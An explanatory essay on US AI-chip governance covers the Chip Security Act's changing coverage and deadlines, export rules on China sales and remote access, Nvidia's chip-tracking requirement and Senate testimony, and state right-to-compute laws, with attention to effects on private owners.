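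The Act's effect on gaming cards has changed between versions. The original text, in Rep. Huizenga's office's *Chip Security Act* (2025), defines the covered chips by their export classification, the number under which American regulators list a product. The main number for AI chips is 3A090. It depends largely on "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies speed by bits per number, as the annotated treaty does. With speed in trillions of operations per second, an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

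$$989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$$

3A090 covers a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more even if nobody designed or marketed it for data centers. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, is covered because it reaches about 6,700 in its faster, less precise mode. The RTX 5080 reaches about 3,600 and is not covered. The 2025 bill would therefore have required security mechanisms on exported RTX 5090s.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the later version offered for the defense bill in June, fixes this by excluding chips and products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", while keeping the 3A090 classification. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to keep updating the definition so that it covers only data-center products. Unless the negotiators have removed that exclusion, no gaming card now on sale falls within the Act.

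The exclusion might also help owners of a DGX Station, a desktop workstation with a data-center chip, because the amendment excludes *products* that aren't meant for data centers even if they contain a covered chip. A Commerce Department lawyer could probably argue for or against applying the exclusion to the DGX Station.

### What the Act would require abroad

Under the June amendment, the Secretary could accept several kinds of "chip security mechanism". Auditors could visit the buyer's site and count the chips, an American company that keeps control of its chips abroad could certify that it still has them all, or a chip could answer a timing signal from a trusted server. The Secretary could also approve other methods and require different ones for different regions or companies.

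The Chip Security Act's deadlines have become longer and some of its duties weaker since 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original bill with the version the House committee passed. Rehman is a blogger who wants an international pause on AI and has no legal training, but the official text of the June amendment has the same main deadlines that Rehman reports.

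| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | All chips in the listed export classes | Only those designed or marketed for data centers |
| First security mechanisms | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required within 180 days | Commerce may require them in its final rule, due within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
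| Stronger mechanisms, if the study supports them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |

If the president signs the defense bill in December 2026, exported chips might not need any mechanism until December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman also complains that the audits are only "periodic". A smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors also visit at short notice.

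The provision that may matter most to private owners would allow, but not require, the Secretary to keep a record of exported chips, including "the location and current end-user of each such product", and to make anyone who designs, sells or transports them supply the information. This would be a registry of data-center chips outside the United States. Its count would start at a different point from that of Shavit's directory, because the amendment doesn't apply the security requirements to companies that only manufacture chips, such as TSMC.

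The amendment has no minimum quantity, so if a hobbyist in Canada imported one H100 from the United States, the record could include the hobbyist's name and the chip's location. A later sale to another Canadian would be an "in-country transfer", which the Act also covers. An American who kept an H100 at home would have no duty under the Act, but selling it to the hobbyist in Canada would be an export.

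Rehman, who supports an AI treaty, wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it "could prove super useful for treaty verification later". The hope is that records meant to stop smuggling will later help enforce limits on AI. This doesn't show that Congress has the same plan, and the sponsors talk about China. But opponents of registries can reasonably raise the point, since nothing in the amendment requires the government to delete the record when smuggling stops being a problem.

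### Whether the Act rules out kill switches

Reuters reported in May 2025, shortly before the bill appeared, that Foster wanted legislation directing regulators to write rules for tracking AI chips after sale and for stopping a chip from starting up if its owner didn't have the proper export license. Foster, a physicist who has designed computer chips, thought the technology for tracking was already available. The start-up lock would be harder to build, but he wanted detailed discussions of it to begin.

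The proposal concerned export licenses and targeted chips smuggled to China. It was not a plan to make Americans license their computers. But a chip that checks for permission before it starts could enforce a domestic license just as well if Congress later created one.

The June amendment does not include Foster's lock. Under the section's rules of construction, nothing in it may "be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch, a mechanism that confines a chip to one area, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, or to apply the section's requirements to chips inside the United States.

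This protects owners less than it may seem to, because Congress would be declining to require kill switches without forbidding them. CSIS had described the draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process, but the June wording is weaker. The amendment also leaves the department's other export powers unchanged and directs it to study methods to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips. A future Secretary who wanted a start-up lock on exported chips couldn't cite this Act as requiring one, but might look for authority elsewhere. Export law provides much less authority over chips that stay in the United States.

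The objection that tracking is technically infeasible has become hard to maintain. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review, in which he recalled the private reaction of Nvidia's own representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing and Nvidia didn't confirm his account, so it rests on Foster's word. But a few weeks later Nvidia made tracking compulsory for some of its customers.

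### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that critics of Plan A have already accepted similar rules. He lists five controls on AI chips, including identity checks on customers and laboratory tests, and writes that the Trump administration "quietly enacted all of them this January". The official text in the Federal Register (2026) supports much of the list, but not the impression that these are general rules for buying chips.

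The rule covers applications to export chips from the United States to China or Macau if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is within these limits, but its newest products are not. Before January, the Commerce Department normally refused such applications. It now considers them case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions, some of which correspond to Alexander's five controls.

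| Alexander's description | What the exporter must do |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers check their customers' identities | Confirm that the buyer isn't a prohibited party and the chips aren't for military use |
| Customers check their own customers | Obtain a description of the buyer's identity checks and list remote users linked to China and seven other places |
| Customers won't disclose model weights without informing the government | Verify that a buyer who rents out the chips won't transfer weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission |
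| Chipmakers certify the physical security of their customers' customers | Describe the physical security of the final recipient |
| A laboratory tests all the chips | Have an independent American laboratory review every shipment, though it may test only a sample |

His descriptions are roughly right, though he exaggerates somewhat about the laboratory. His larger point is weaker, because an American company that buys 10,000 H200s for a data center in Texas doesn't have to meet any of these conditions, and neither does a student who buys one. The exporter does the paperwork, and only for a sale that the government would otherwise probably have blocked. The Commerce Department expected about 100 additional applications a year.

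Alexander acknowledges later in his essay that the rules were part of a plan to sell some chips to China. But Plan A would put similar duties on factories, buyers and data centers everywhere. Someone can support conditions on sales to a rival country and still oppose similar ones at home, just as many people accept customs inspections at the border but not searches of their garages.

The conditions may not matter much in practice either. Eastland reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China by late 2026. Congress was also preparing to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the defense bill. The act would block sales of the more advanced Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months.

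### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company that can rent chips in Malaysia doesn't need to smuggle them. For years the Commerce Department advised that selling computing time wasn't an export, because the customer received no chip, software or technology. In November 2026 the department reversed this guidance for large amounts of AI computing.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains the new rule. An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China, Macau or another listed country access to more than 12 million TPP. Companies whose ultimate parent is based there count too. Regulators add up the capacity of linked data centers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts the threshold to about 750 H100s,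 and the arithmetic agrees:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760$$

A threshold of 760 H100s is more than 47 times the size of the cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored. Running at half their peak speed, that many chips could reach MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in about a month. The threshold suits a government that wants to stop a rival from training leading models, but it is far too high for a government that fears any large training run.

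The rule can apply long after a sale. If a data center in Thailand bought its chips legally and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a U.S. license. Operators that already provide this much access must obtain a license within 90 days of the rule's effective date to continue. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the effective date as November 19, which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027.

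This goes further than recording ownership, since the US government is regulating what a foreign owner does with chips it already has. Suppliers must also find out whether a data center's customers have ties to the listed countries, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. A hobbyist in France who rents one GPU for an afternoon is far below the threshold, but the cloud company may have to know who the hobbyist is to show that.

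The department's power to do this is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had asked Congress for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought its existing powers weren't enough. A data center operator could cite that request in court. Congress may settle the question first, because the AI Overwatch Act also has provisions on remote access.

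A second part of the rule comes closer to the individual buyer. It requires a license to send specified advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Companies headquartered in the United States can avoid the license if the department receives the required monthly reports. These reports already form a partial sales registry for the five countries, since each one lists the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date.

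A private buyer in Singapore can't use the exemption for American companies. If the chip is one of the specified types and no other exception applies, the seller would need a license to transfer even one. The treatment of an RTX 5090 is less clear, because it is on the 3A090 list but regulators have often treated it more leniently than data-center chips. The rule doesn't cover an American buyer of either product.

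Other governments are starting to collect their own information. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use.

### Nvidia's tracking requirement

A seller can require tracking even if the law doesn't. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that AI-focused cloud companies outside the US, often called neoclouds, would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking which chips a customer has and where they are. The information would be available for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia would also visit sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

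Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That number is only about 2.5% of the roughly 4 million chips the company has sold from the H100's generation alone, and it is smaller than the 140,000 chips that smugglers sent to China in 2024, by one estimate. The new requirement should raise the share, but according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, Nvidia hadn't announced any penalty for customers who don't comply.

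The requirement doesn't apply to gaming cards, American customers or buyers of a single data-center GPU. But it shows how quickly voluntary tracking can become compulsory, since some customers had to use the software about a year after Nvidia introduced it as an option. No legislature voted on the change, and customers who dislike it have few other places to buy comparable chips.

Nvidia made the announcement the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, began two days of questioning in Congress. Transformer reported that Huang had said in 2025 there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but on December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes him as saying this happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers'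 customer." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export law and hadn't knowingly sold to smugglers.

Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that the Justice Department is investigating, and about Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. Huang said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips. But he said Nvidia's staff had tried to check its shipments, which often sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them. Eventually, he said, "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

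The GPUs in the boxes were switched off, so they couldn't respond to a timing signal or run Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia could only have found them by sending someone to look. Huang nevertheless presented the software to senators as a way "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", as quoted in Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). The software can help once the machines are running, but site visits matter more before then.

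Lawmakers from both parties wanted stricter controls. In his opening statement, Scott complained of smuggling, middlemen in other countries and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). After the closed sessions that week, Representative Brian Mast said that Nvidia had probably had "controls like a video game chip making company" (KIOS, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*). He complained that Nvidia hadn't treated AI chips differently enough from gaming cards, which is a reason to separate the two markets further.

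Senator Elizabeth Warren summarized the bills in terms much broader than their text. By Eastland's account, she said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Read literally, that would include the processor in an exported laptop, much as "all GPUs sold" would include gaming cards. Congress would enact the narrower text of the bills, but an owner who hears only the slogan could expect a wider law.

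### State laws on a right to compute

Some state legislators have tried to protect computer owners in advance. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, limits government restrictions on privately owning computing resources or using them for lawful purposes. Its definition of computing resources includes hardware, software and algorithms, so it covers both gaming PCs and data centers.

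Under the Act's strict legal test, a restriction must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This is close to the test that American courts use for laws that restrict free speech. The compelling interests the Act lists include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, dealing with nuisances such as data center noise, and making sure that AI-controlled critical infrastructure has a risk management plan.

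If Montana tried to register every gaming PC, the Act would require it to explain why a rule for large clusters wouldn't be enough, and the state would probably lose. A registry of AI data centers would have a better chance, because the state could point to a specific danger and leave most owners alone.

State Senator Daniel Zolnikov sponsored the bill, and the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana, campaigned for it. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has adopted its own version. New Hampshire legislators proposed adding a similar right to the state constitution.

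None of this could stop a federal registry, because under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. If Congress required owners to register H100s, a Montanan who refused couldn't use the state Act as a defense and would have to argue that Congress had exceeded its powers or violated the federal Constitution.

A state could refuse to help enforce a federal GPU registry. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't make local police carry out background checks on gun buyers. By the same reasoning, the federal government probably couldn't order Montana's sheriffs to check who owns a GPU, and would have to send its own officers or put the duty on sellers. That would be inconvenient for a registry of every home computer but would make little difference to one that covers a few hundred data centers.

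Computer owners who want protection from the federal government need a federal law. Gun owners have one in the Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986, which forbids federal agencies to use their rulemaking powers to create a general registry of guns or gun owners. Congress could write a similar ban for personal computers and still track data-center chips. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but only by a public vote. By contrast, the June text of the Chip Security Act leaves the Secretary of Commerce to keep the definition of a covered chip up to date.
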